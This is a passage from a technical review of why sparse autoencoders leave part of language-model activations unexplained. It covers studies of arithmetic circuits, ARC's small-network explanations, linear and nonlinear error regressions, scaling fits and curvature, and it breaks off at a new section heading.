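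The guarantee weakens because small errors can add up in the worst case even if they never do so in practice. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained parts each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. If the directions are random, the changes typically add up to about 0.1, which is too small to change the answer. If they all lower the lead, they add up to 1, and the model gets the answer wrong. A proof has to rule out the second case by showing why the errors do not all push in the same direction.

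Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. In the product, one simple pattern was about 620 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that pattern caused little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the discarded parts combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing. Multiplying the matrices in full avoided this but made the proof longer.

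Gross and colleagues describe what their explanation of a model leaves out as structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise does not build up from layer to layer. A proof that used SAE latents to describe a language model would face the same difficulty, because it would have to show that the reconstruction error could never change an answer, even if it never did in practice. They suggest estimating the noise's typical effect instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

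Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Someone who designs such inputs is looking for the worst case. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when trying to understand a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced.

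## The view that the error resists human description

Part of the error could matter to the network without fitting any label that people would recognize, such as "French text" or "Tuesday". Removing that part would make the model's predictions worse, so it would not be noise. Whether something can be described depends on who has to read the description and how long it can be, so this view is partly a claim about people.

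### Some features are directions, but is everything?

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two claims that interpretability researchers often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent many things as directions, and he thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong claim is that they represent everything, or nearly everything, this way. Finding more things that are represented as directions does little to support the strong claim, especially since an SAE can only return directions.

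Researchers also tend to assume that each direction makes sense in isolation. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the counterexample of a variable that counts the passes through a loop. It has a definite function but matches nothing in the program's input or output, and only someone who understands the program can say what it is for. He does not claim that anyone has found such a counter in a language model, but he would find it surprising if every internal variable had a meaning outside the network. He saw a milder case in small Pythia models. In the circuit he was studying, some latents seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural, but their role looked narrower in the texts that activated them most strongly. He concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary.

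His other argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program finds a knight's legal moves by looking up an internal representation of the rule. Something must still apply the rule, and if that also requires looking up a representation, the explanation never ends. Some machinery must therefore behave correctly without representing the rule anywhere. Dennett calls this tacit representation. When the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another because of a deep search, the reason may not be stored in any single place. Smith doubts that language models contain a literal search like this. But if some of their knowledge is tacit, Claude could know about a San Francisco coffee shop without having a direction for it, which weakens Olah's inference from knowledge to missing features.

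Smith later wrote that he should have called the strong hypothesis wrong rather than possibly wrong. The essay shows that the hypothesis does not follow from the evidence, but it does not identify any part of a language model that lacks a description. If a mechanism had a clear function but nobody could usefully break it down into directions, Smith would count that as evidence against the hypothesis. He concedes that its defenders could respond by widening the meaning of "feature".

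The argument also does not predict a large reconstruction error. If a loop counter has its own direction, an SAE can learn it like any other feature, producing a latent that nobody can label. Tacit knowledge is in the weights and may add only its result to the activation. The view explains the error only if the things people cannot describe are also hard for a sparse dictionary to reconstruct. This could happen if a computation left many small intermediate values in the residual stream at once.

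### Three strengths of the claim

The error might resist human description for several reasons. People may lack a word for a concept that they could learn to recognize. A description may exist but be too long for anyone to take in, such as a list of thousands of small rules. More fundamentally, there may be no description shorter than the computation itself, so that the only way to know what the network will do is to run it.

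A missing word is the least serious obstacle. Bhalla and colleagues found a shape for the degree of measurement error in scientific text that was new to researchers, but a short phrase was enough to describe it. Better evidence for a missing concept would be a latent whose activity people cannot label from examples but can learn to predict once they see what the network uses it for. If ordinary phrases were enough to describe the latent, as attempts to rebuild activations from written descriptions might show, no concept would be missing. If people still could not predict its activity after long practice, the problem would be more than vocabulary.

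### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is the best-studied case in which a full description of a language model's computation may be too long for people to understand. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how Llama 3 8B and three other models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activation of one component at a time with its value from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to produce correct answers.

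Each of these neurons works roughly like a rule. One fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the model's score for the numbers in that range, which include the correct answer, 158. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, when both are the same, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. A few rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. If a result is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and lies between 10 and 19, it must be 14. Seventeen rules (two for odd and even, five for remainders and ten for ranges) can pick out any answer from 0 to 99, while a table of all the sums with those answers would have 5,050 entries.

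Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than an algorithm or a memorized table. They listed rule types by hand, and a program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one type. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. However, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

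Each of these rules is easy to read, but there are thousands of them for whole numbers up to 1,000 alone. The descriptions are also incomplete, because a neuron counted as a match if its strongest inputs overlapped with the rule by 60%. The researchers could not clearly identify a pattern in the neurons that matched no rule.

### Shorter accounts of the same arithmetic

Later work has shortened the description of addition considerably. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models, including GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, represent a number a approximately by nine values:

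a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The value a gives a straight line, and each period T gives a circle. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, the way you add hours on a clock. On this account, a neuron that fires when the result is even is just responding to one of the circles, and many separate rules could be parts of a single method.

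In some GPT-J layers, inserting the part of an activation described by the nine values for the sum restored the correct answer better than inserting the part described by 27 principal components. Replacing the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values predicted by the scheme preserved about 75% of the performance. But the researchers could not isolate the step that turns the circles for two numbers into the circles for their sum. The scheme also did worse than principal components on division, multiplication and a simple equation.

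In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced that step in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The neurons form separate groups, one for each period, and the model uses the same ones for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant part of the activation from a month question to an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The circle of months did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so this model does not seem to calculate by moving around that circle, although the earlier work on Mistral 7B might suggest that it does. The account is probably incomplete, because changing the answer through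 the number circles required making them ten times larger than normal.

The same neurons also work across different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama models. Where a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The shared neurons are in late layers, so copying them may partly just carry over the finished answer. Their labels were less stable. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons had the same rule type in all three formats, although the types overlapped substantially. Requiring a match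 in all three formats is a strict test, but the result fits Smith's warning that a component's meaning can depend on where the network uses it.

Researchers have not settled on one description. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also lists evidence for separate groups of neurons for each decimal place and for attention heads that handle carried digits. For comparisons of quantities, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) specifies several candidate explanations in advance, including the correct rule, and tests which one best predicts the model's behavior. This makes it possible to measure how much accuracy is lost by using a shorter description.

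That trade-off is the right test of whether a description must be too long. The claim gains support if covering more problems always takes proportionally more rules and every attempt to merge rules loses accuracy, and it loses support if a compact scheme also works on tasks that researchers did not use to find it. The month results count against the claim for addition, but the question remains open for multiplication and division.

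### Explanations that people need not understand

A short explanation could exist without people being able to follow it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, is looking for explanations that an algorithm could find and use even if nobody could read them. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation is an estimate of a network's loss or accuracy deduced from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Guessing 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten options counts as a very crude explanation. Unlike the proofs that Gross and colleagues attempted, these estimates do not have to cover the worst case.

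ARC judges an estimate in two ways. The practical test is whether it comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. A fact that could equally well have been false adds one bit, and two numbers that agree to one part in 2,048 add 11 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights, which cannot exceed the size of the weights.

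The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 parameters. It takes two numbers and reports the position of the second largest, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 times. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, any difference between the coefficients favors the correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to about one part in 2,048, and the remaining difference accounts for the error rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients and 22 for the two near-equalities. At 32 bits per parameter, the network would take 320 bits.

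This method does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that does the same task for three numbers, but it has not managed to explain one with 432 parameters that handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of the larger network's neurons have clear roles. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and others track the largest number with one position left out. Leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest, and ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But the analysis covers only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, most of the others have dense connections, and the approximations become less accurate for more complex neurons. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still presented these small models as uninterpreted.

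The task and the network that ARC built by hand both have short descriptions, but nobody has yet found one for how the trained network does the task. This is some evidence that a simple task does not guarantee a simple mechanism, but weak evidence that no short description exists. ARC thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. His main argument is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they found, and that neural networks are more complex but not different in kind. This record may somewhat overstate how often explanations can be found, since people tend to study problems on which they can make progress. Christiano, who leads ARC, is less confident that researchers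 can find the explanations with reasonable resources, and puts the chance below 50%. Finding them would not necessarily make networks readable. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

A single explanation that passed ARC's stricter test would refute the claim that no short description exists for that network. No comparable result could confirm the claim, because no general method can prove that a particular long string of bits cannot be shortened by ten bits or more. Fewer than 1 in 500 random strings can be shortened that much, but trained weights are not random, so this figure does not apply to them. The best evidence for the claim would be a consistent pattern in which methods that reliably explain small networks fail on slightly larger ones, no matter how much computation they use.

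### Structures that people later described

The best reply to all three versions of the claim is that researchers have since described several structures that once seemed opaque. An early example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. With only one circle, the neighbors of the correct answer would also get high scores, so the network uses several circles that turn at different speeds, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

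Other networks then seemed to solve the same task differently, for example by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes these solutions as versions of a single method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which any number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one. The number of different circles grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so the description stays short for larger versions of the task. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku also looked like separate fragments until researchers recognized its shape.

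These cases show that people can fail to describe something because they haven't tried hard enough or lack suitable tools. But the cases all involve addition or counting, for which people already had exact mathematics and knew roughly what to look for. People have no similar guide to how a model assesses whether an argument is persuasive. Even a precisely defined task can be hard to explain. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers is no harder to define than addition, yet ARC's 432-parameter network for this task remains mostly unexplained.

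## What the error contains and whether larger dictionaries remove it

Measurement can settle part of the disagreement. In their dark matter study, Engels and colleagues tested how much of the reconstruction error a linear map can predict from the activation. They used 329 published SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and kept only the tokens after position 200, because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. Of the remaining 247,000 or so activations, they used 150,000 to fit each map and the rest to test it.

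### How predictable the error is

They ran two regressions for each SAE. The first predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix B and an offset b:

e ≈ Bx + b

The second predicts only the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The score in both cases is R² on the test activations, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

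Predicting the SAE's error from the activation gave an R² of 0.15 to 0.72 for the error vector and 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared length. The activation therefore predicts the size of the error on a token well, but its direction much less reliably. The error vector was harder to predict for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents.

There is no trivial reason why the squared length of the error is predictable. Engels and colleagues also tried to predict it from the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's prediction loss. Each did clearly worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better.

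They summarize the result for the error vector as "about half". This summary is loose, both because the values range so widely and because the score, as Shi and colleagues point out, is an unweighted average of separate R² values, one for each entry of the vector. Suppose the error has two entries with variances of 9 and 1, and the map predicts them with R² values of 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, but the map explains only (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1) / 10 = 26% of the error's variance. If the two R² values were swapped, the average would still be 0.5, but the map would explain 74% of the variance.

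### What the nonlinear error is

The map splits the error into two parts. The linear error is the prediction Bx + b, and the nonlinear error is the rest. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error to the SAE's reconstruction.

The name suggests that nonlinear error comes from features with nonlinear shapes, but a little algebra shows that it need not. The error is x − x̂, and the map already has x, so the only thing it can get wrong is x̂. Therefore

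nonlinear error = (best linear prediction of x̂ from x) − x̂

The nonlinear error measures how far the SAE's reconstruction is from being a linear function of the activation. Principal component analysis produces a linear reconstruction, so all of its error is linear error, even when it leaves most of the variance unexplained. An SAE is nonlinear because it sets most strengths to zero. It will normally have some nonlinear error, whatever the activations contain, unless it reconstructs them perfectly.

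Ordinary missing features can also end up in the nonlinear part. Suppose that an SAE perfectly reconstructs every feature it has learned, that the features it lacks hold a share m of the variance, and that the two groups are uncorrelated. If the missing features occupy dimensions of their own, the map can read them off and the error is entirely linear. But if they are spread over the same dimensions as the learned features, in the same proportions, the map cannot tell the two groups apart. The best it can do is multiply the whole activation (measured from its mean) by m. It then predicts only a share m of the error, which leaves

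nonlinear FVU = m (1 − m)

When m = 0.31, the map predicts 31% of the error and the nonlinear FVU is 0.21, even though the error consists only of missing features.

### A formula with three sources of error

Engels and colleagues interpret their results with a model in which the error has three sources:

error = dense part + error introduced by the SAE + unlearned features

The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as Gaussian noise or an onion code. The introduced error is the difference between what the learned features contribute and what the SAE returns for them. The last term is the sum of the features that have no latent. The formula covers most views about dark matter, although it groups noise and unusual shapes together in the dense part.

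Two assumptions connect this formula to the regression: no linear map can predict any of the introduced error, and the dense part and the unlearned features occupy different dimensions from the learned features. If both held, the linear error would be exactly the dense part plus the unlearned features, and the nonlinear error would be exactly what the SAE introduces. As the dictionary grew and learned the remaining features, the linear error would shrink toward the dense part alone.

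To check this, they needed activations with known contents. They took the reconstructions of one SAE, with 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and treated them as if they were activations. These are sparse sums of known directions by construction. The researchers then passed them through the same SAE again, removing some latents to imitate unlearned features. They added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate a dense part, and to the output to imitate introduced error. Finally, they estimated both amounts with the regression:

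| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense part | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method works well on these data, apart from a slight tendency to count dense noise as introduced error. But the test is built so that both assumptions hold, or nearly hold. The noise added to the output is random and unrelated to the input, so no map from the input could predict it, whereas a real SAE's mistakes depend on the activation, and some of them, such as shrinkage, are partly linear. The simulated features are also directions that an SAE has already separated, and the features it missed may not be separable directions.

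A second check failed. Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving some directions out. There was no dense part and no introduced error, so the nonlinear FVU should have been zero. Instead it traced a parabola as they left out more directions, peaking in the middle. They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real SAE latents. The calculation above gives a more specific reason. Random directions spread evenly over all dimensions, and m(1 − m) is a parabola that peaks at m = 1/2. Whether the nonlinear error of a real SAE is mostly introduced error therefore depends on how much its missing features overlap with those it has learned, which nobody has measured.

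### Comparing the two parts

If the linear error consists largely of unlearned features and the nonlinear error does not, the two should behave differently. One test of this again uses the squared length. Suppose a vector is a sum of two perpendicular features, A with strength 2 and B with strength 3, each either present or absent. The direction 2A + 3B then gives a reading of 4 when only A is present, 9 when only B is present, and 13 when both are, which equals the vector's squared length in each case. A vector made of many nearly perpendicular features should therefore have a squared length that is easy to predict from the activation, provided each feature's strength does not vary much.

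Whole activations passed this test almost perfectly, which is good evidence that they behave like sums of directions. The linear error also did well, but the nonlinear error did noticeably worse. This supports the view that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, though it does not show what that error contains instead. A circle centered on the origin would also fail the test, because every point on it has the same squared length, but the component along any fixed direction averages zero around the circle.

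Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part. They started from a dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one for the nonlinear error had 0.59. They also had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations for 1,000 random latents from each SAE and use them to predict where the latents would fire. The latents for the linear error scored about five percentage points higher.

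Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The new SAE left more than half of the linear error unexplained, while the original SAE leaves about 31% of the activation unexplained. If the linear error consisted of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture, the new SAE might have reconstructed it better. Rare features could explain the poor result, since a new SAE would learn only the most common of the remaining features. The difference in interpretability is hard to interpret because frozen random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones on tests of this kind.

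Next, the researchers ran the model with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the lost prediction quality returned. Each part recovered a share roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more. Adding the nonlinear part back improves the predictions, so it cannot all be noise that the network never uses.

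Some of the error also consists of information that other dictionaries have captured. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Linear maps from the SAE reconstructions of these components predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because the negative of that reconstruction is one of the two terms in the nonlinear error.

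Gradient pursuit, the stronger search for latents described earlier, hardly changed the nonlinear error. If sparse autoencoders introduce that error, the dictionary itself and the limit on active latents are more likely causes than the search for latents.

O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs have a smaller and less linearly predictable error, which is the best independent support for this reading of the linear part. But their data do not show whether the nonlinear part survives in larger dictionaries, because they raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as the dictionaries grew, changing width and sparsity together. They also trained every dictionary on 49 million tokens, only about 47 per latent for the largest.

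### A power law with a constant

To see what happens as dictionaries grow, Engels and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 near 60. As Gao and colleagues had done for GPT-4, they fitted a power law plus a constant. Shi and colleagues give the result as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

where width is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents, the second term is 0.125 and the FVU is 0.31. For 131,072 latents, the second term is 0.065 and the FVU is 0.25. For about a million, they are 0.033 and 0.22. Each doubling removes about 20% of the second term and nothing from the first, so a dictionary of 47 million latents would still have an FVU of 0.196.

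The constant is an extrapolation. Nobody has trained an SAE with an FVU of 0.186 at this L0 and found that it stopped improving. A curve without any constant, 0.70 × width^(−0.084), agrees with the fit at both 16,384 latents and about a million, and the two are hard to tell apart in between:

| Latents | FVU with the constant | FVU without a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 26.1% |
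| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| 1 billion | 19.0% | 12.3% |

Within the measured range, the curves differ by about one percentage point. At a billion latents they differ by almost seven, and beyond that one levels off while the other goes to zero. Small distortions in the data could therefore greatly change the constant. Undertraining could be one such distortion, because the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries had less training per latent than the smaller ones. This would raise the error of the largest dictionaries and make the curve look flatter than it is.

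Undertraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues also needed a constant for SAEs trained until they stopped improving. But their results show that the constant depends heavily on the kind of fit. The formula that gives 18% to 20% for GPT-4 at typical sparsities would still give about 15% with 1,000 active latents. When they instead fitted the lowest error achievable with a given amount of computation, also for GPT-4, the constant was 9%.

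In the same formula, larger dictionaries help more when more latents can be active. Doubling the dictionary reduces the error, excluding the constant, by 11% with 32 active latents and by 14% with 128. With the number of active latents fixed, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

The constant therefore depends on the model, the layer and the sparsity limit. An unlimited dictionary could in principle bring the error to zero, so the constant cannot be permanent. But the fits show that, at a fixed L0, making current dictionaries ten or a hundred times larger would probably remove less of the error than the first increases in size did.

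### Which part shrinks

At the middle layers with the most SAEs (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), larger dictionaries at a fixed L0 had less linear error but about the same nonlinear FVU. The nonlinear FVU fell when more latents could be active. At four other layers, it also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but Engels and colleagues had too few SAEs there to be certain.

Their formula allows a rough breakdown for layer 20. The two parts of the error were about equal with 16,384 latents, so each was about 16% of the activation's variance. If the nonlinear part stays at 16% and the total approaches 18.6%, the dense part is the difference, or about 3%. Unlearned features then account for everything that shrinks:

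| Latents | Introduced by the SAE | Dense part | Unlearned features | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16% | 3% | 12% | 31% |
| 1,048,576 | 16% | 3% | 3% | 22% |

On this reading, missing features account for about 40% of the error in a small dictionary and only a small part of it in a large one, and the method itself is the main source of error. Noise and unusual shapes would have to fall within the small dense part, unless the regression has wrongly counted some of them as introduced error.

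The assumption that missing features do not add to the nonlinear error is weak. If all of the error came from missing features that overlapped completely with the learned ones, the nonlinear FVU would be m(1 − m), where m is the total FVU. It would fall only from 21% to 17% as m fell from 31% to 22%, which could look constant on a graph with few points. But with complete overlap, the map would predict only 31% of the error at 16,384 latents, and it predicted about half. Partial overlap is still possible, in which case some of the 16% would come from missing features.

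The sparsity limit may also contribute to the error, because an SAE with a fixed L0 may have to leave out features that its dictionary contains. This error would stay constant as the dictionary grew but fall as L0 rose, as the nonlinear FVU did. It would be a failure of the method, but raising L0 would fix it without a different kind of dictionary.

### Large dictionaries fail on the same tokens

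Average error doesn't show whether a larger dictionary removes a little error from every token or all of it from a few. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's by a single fixed number. This worked well for every pair, though less well the more the two SAEs differed in size. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly the same ones that a large SAE reconstructs badly. When the researchers split the error on individual tokens, the linear part shrank as SAEs got larger and the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same, so the pattern in the averages also holds for individual tokens.

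The steady improvement fits better if a typical token contains many weak features without latents, and a larger dictionary learns some of them. If the error came from one or two strong features instead, a larger dictionary that learned one of them would do much better on the tokens that contain it and no better on others, so the order of easy and hard tokens would change a good deal. The steady improvement also fits an error that does not depend on dictionary size. For example, tokens with more features present would have more error from both interference and the sparsity limit in every SAE.

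In Engels and colleagues' model, the part of the error that persists best predicts how well a larger SAE will perform. Adding the size of a small SAE's nonlinear error improved the prediction, but reduced the unexplained variance by at most 5%. The practical benefit may be larger than the theoretical one, because researchers can use small SAEs to predict where larger ones will fail.

### Why some layers are harder than others

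If the constant comes from the activations, it should differ between layers whose activations have different structure. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometric Wall*, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs that cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured the error relative to the squared length of each activation and excluded the most extreme tokens.

They described each layer's activations with several geometric measures, of which intrinsic dimension and curvature matter most here. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the activations vary locally, and they estimated it from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbors. To measure curvature, they fitted one flat surface to an activation's 30 nearest neighbors and another to its 200 nearest, then compared how much variance each surface left unexplained. If the activations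 lie on a curved surface, the flat surface leaves more variance unexplained in the larger neighborhood.

In the 9B model, the error fell more slowly with dictionary size in layers with higher curvature, and curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in this rate between layers. Curvature also changes with depth, so depth might explain the relationship. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out whole blocks of neighboring layers and predicted them from the others. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the held-out layers with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, better than any of the curves based on depth alone.

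Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to fit a power law with a constant term for the level where the error stops falling. Only six layers, three in each model, had enough sizes. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and dimension also had higher constants. With three layers per model, that agreement would occur by chance one time in 36, so it is suggestive at best. The fits also show that leaving out the constant can distort the estimated rate of improvement. At the three layers of the 2B model, a power law without a constant has exponents that fall from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises. With a constant, all three exponents are between 0.38 and 0.40, so the layers would differ mainly in where the error levels off.

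Curvature and dimension rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial surfaces in which the two varied independently. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Among surfaces of seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the SAEs grew, and curvature explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest size, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly.

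The number seven follows from the limit of 32 active latents. To a first approximation, a surface with d dimensions can bend into at most d(d + 1)/2 further directions, so d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents are enough to cover the surface and its bends. This is 27 for d = 6, which is within the limit, and 35 for d = 7, which exceeds it. The layers of Gemma with fitted constants have about 15 to 26 dimensions, so they would need between 135 and 377 active latents.

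With fewer active latents, the error from curvature can still approach zero as the dictionary grows. Each set of active latents spans a flat space, but different activations can use different sets, which is how the error approaches zero for the circle with one active latent. Zaher and colleagues therefore lack support for their argument that curvature leaves some error even in an infinitely wide dictionary. They conclude more carefully that the residual shrinks only slowly over the sizes that researchers can train, and they leave open whether it persists beyond them.

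These results seem to favor the view that the error contains features of other shapes, and they show that a curved surface can produce something like a constant without noise. But if activations are sums of many separate one-dimensional features, a larger neighborhood will contain tokens with different features present, and these tokens will also depart from the flat surface fitted to that neighborhood. A layer with more features active at once could therefore appear more curved on this measure. The study also does not cleanly separate this explanation from noise, which Zaher and colleagues treat as the extreme case of high intrinsic dimension and no curvature.

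### How curved features could use up a dictionary

Curved features might also increase the error indirectly, by taking latents that the SAE could have used for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as a budget of N latents to divide among features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular spaces, so their losses add up. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the average loss is

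p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it is present. The best division keeps this sum as small as possible.

An ordinary one-dimensional feature needs only one latent, so if all features were of this kind, an SAE with N latents should learn the N most common ones. But the loss on a curved feature may keep falling slowly as more latents represent it. If that feature is very common, the small improvement from another latent can reduce the total loss more than learning a rare feature would.

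Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature falls as n^−β when n latents represent it. Each further latent then reduces that loss by about βn^−(1+β) times the feature's frequency. If α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and only the most common feature is curved, then with 100 million latents, one more latent for the curved feature gains about 2 × 10^−10 of its frequency. Using that latent to learn feature i gains i^−1.5 in the same units, which is smaller for every feature after about the three millionth. The SAE should therefore learn about three million features and use the other 97 million latents on the curved one. In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a β much smaller than α, Michaud and colleagues also found that an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

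With β = 1, the same calculation gives the curved feature only about a million latents, leaving 99 million for other features. In general, if β is greater than α, the number of learned features grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α and all the features are curved, the number grows only as N to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). For example, when α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a tenfold increase in N gives about five times as many learned features. Part of the error would then come from features that remained unlearned because of the shape of the common features.

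Whether real SAEs are in this situation depends on two unknown exponents, α and β. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire, and found that the frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But their model defines this exponent as 1 + α, so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. Because β is positive, every curved feature would then be harmless. Michaud and colleagues also note that feature splitting and combining could distort these frequencies. A more speculative estimate of α, based on how fast language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34.

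To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05, low enough to be a problem even with the smallest positive estimate of α. But when the points also varied in distance from the center, which is more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. They consider this probably the best argument that curved features do not use up the latents in real dictionaries, but they leave the question open.

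They also looked for direct signs of crowding. If thousands of latents covered one curve, many would point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbor that close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. In the one they examined, these neighbors were all dead, so the pairs were not dividing a curve between them. Crowding was more common in an SAE trained on the image model InceptionV1, but the L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicate latents, which would also point in nearly the same direction.

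Evidence from known curves is mixed but mostly reassuring. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B means that real SAEs keep adding latents to a curve past the point where SAEs trained on artificial shapes stop. However, the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku used only ten of ten million latents, so thousands of such curves would still leave nearly all of the dictionary for other features.

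## Whether the model uses what the dictionary misses

An error can be large and predictable and still make no difference to the network's output, which researchers test by changing or removing it.

### The error does more than a random change

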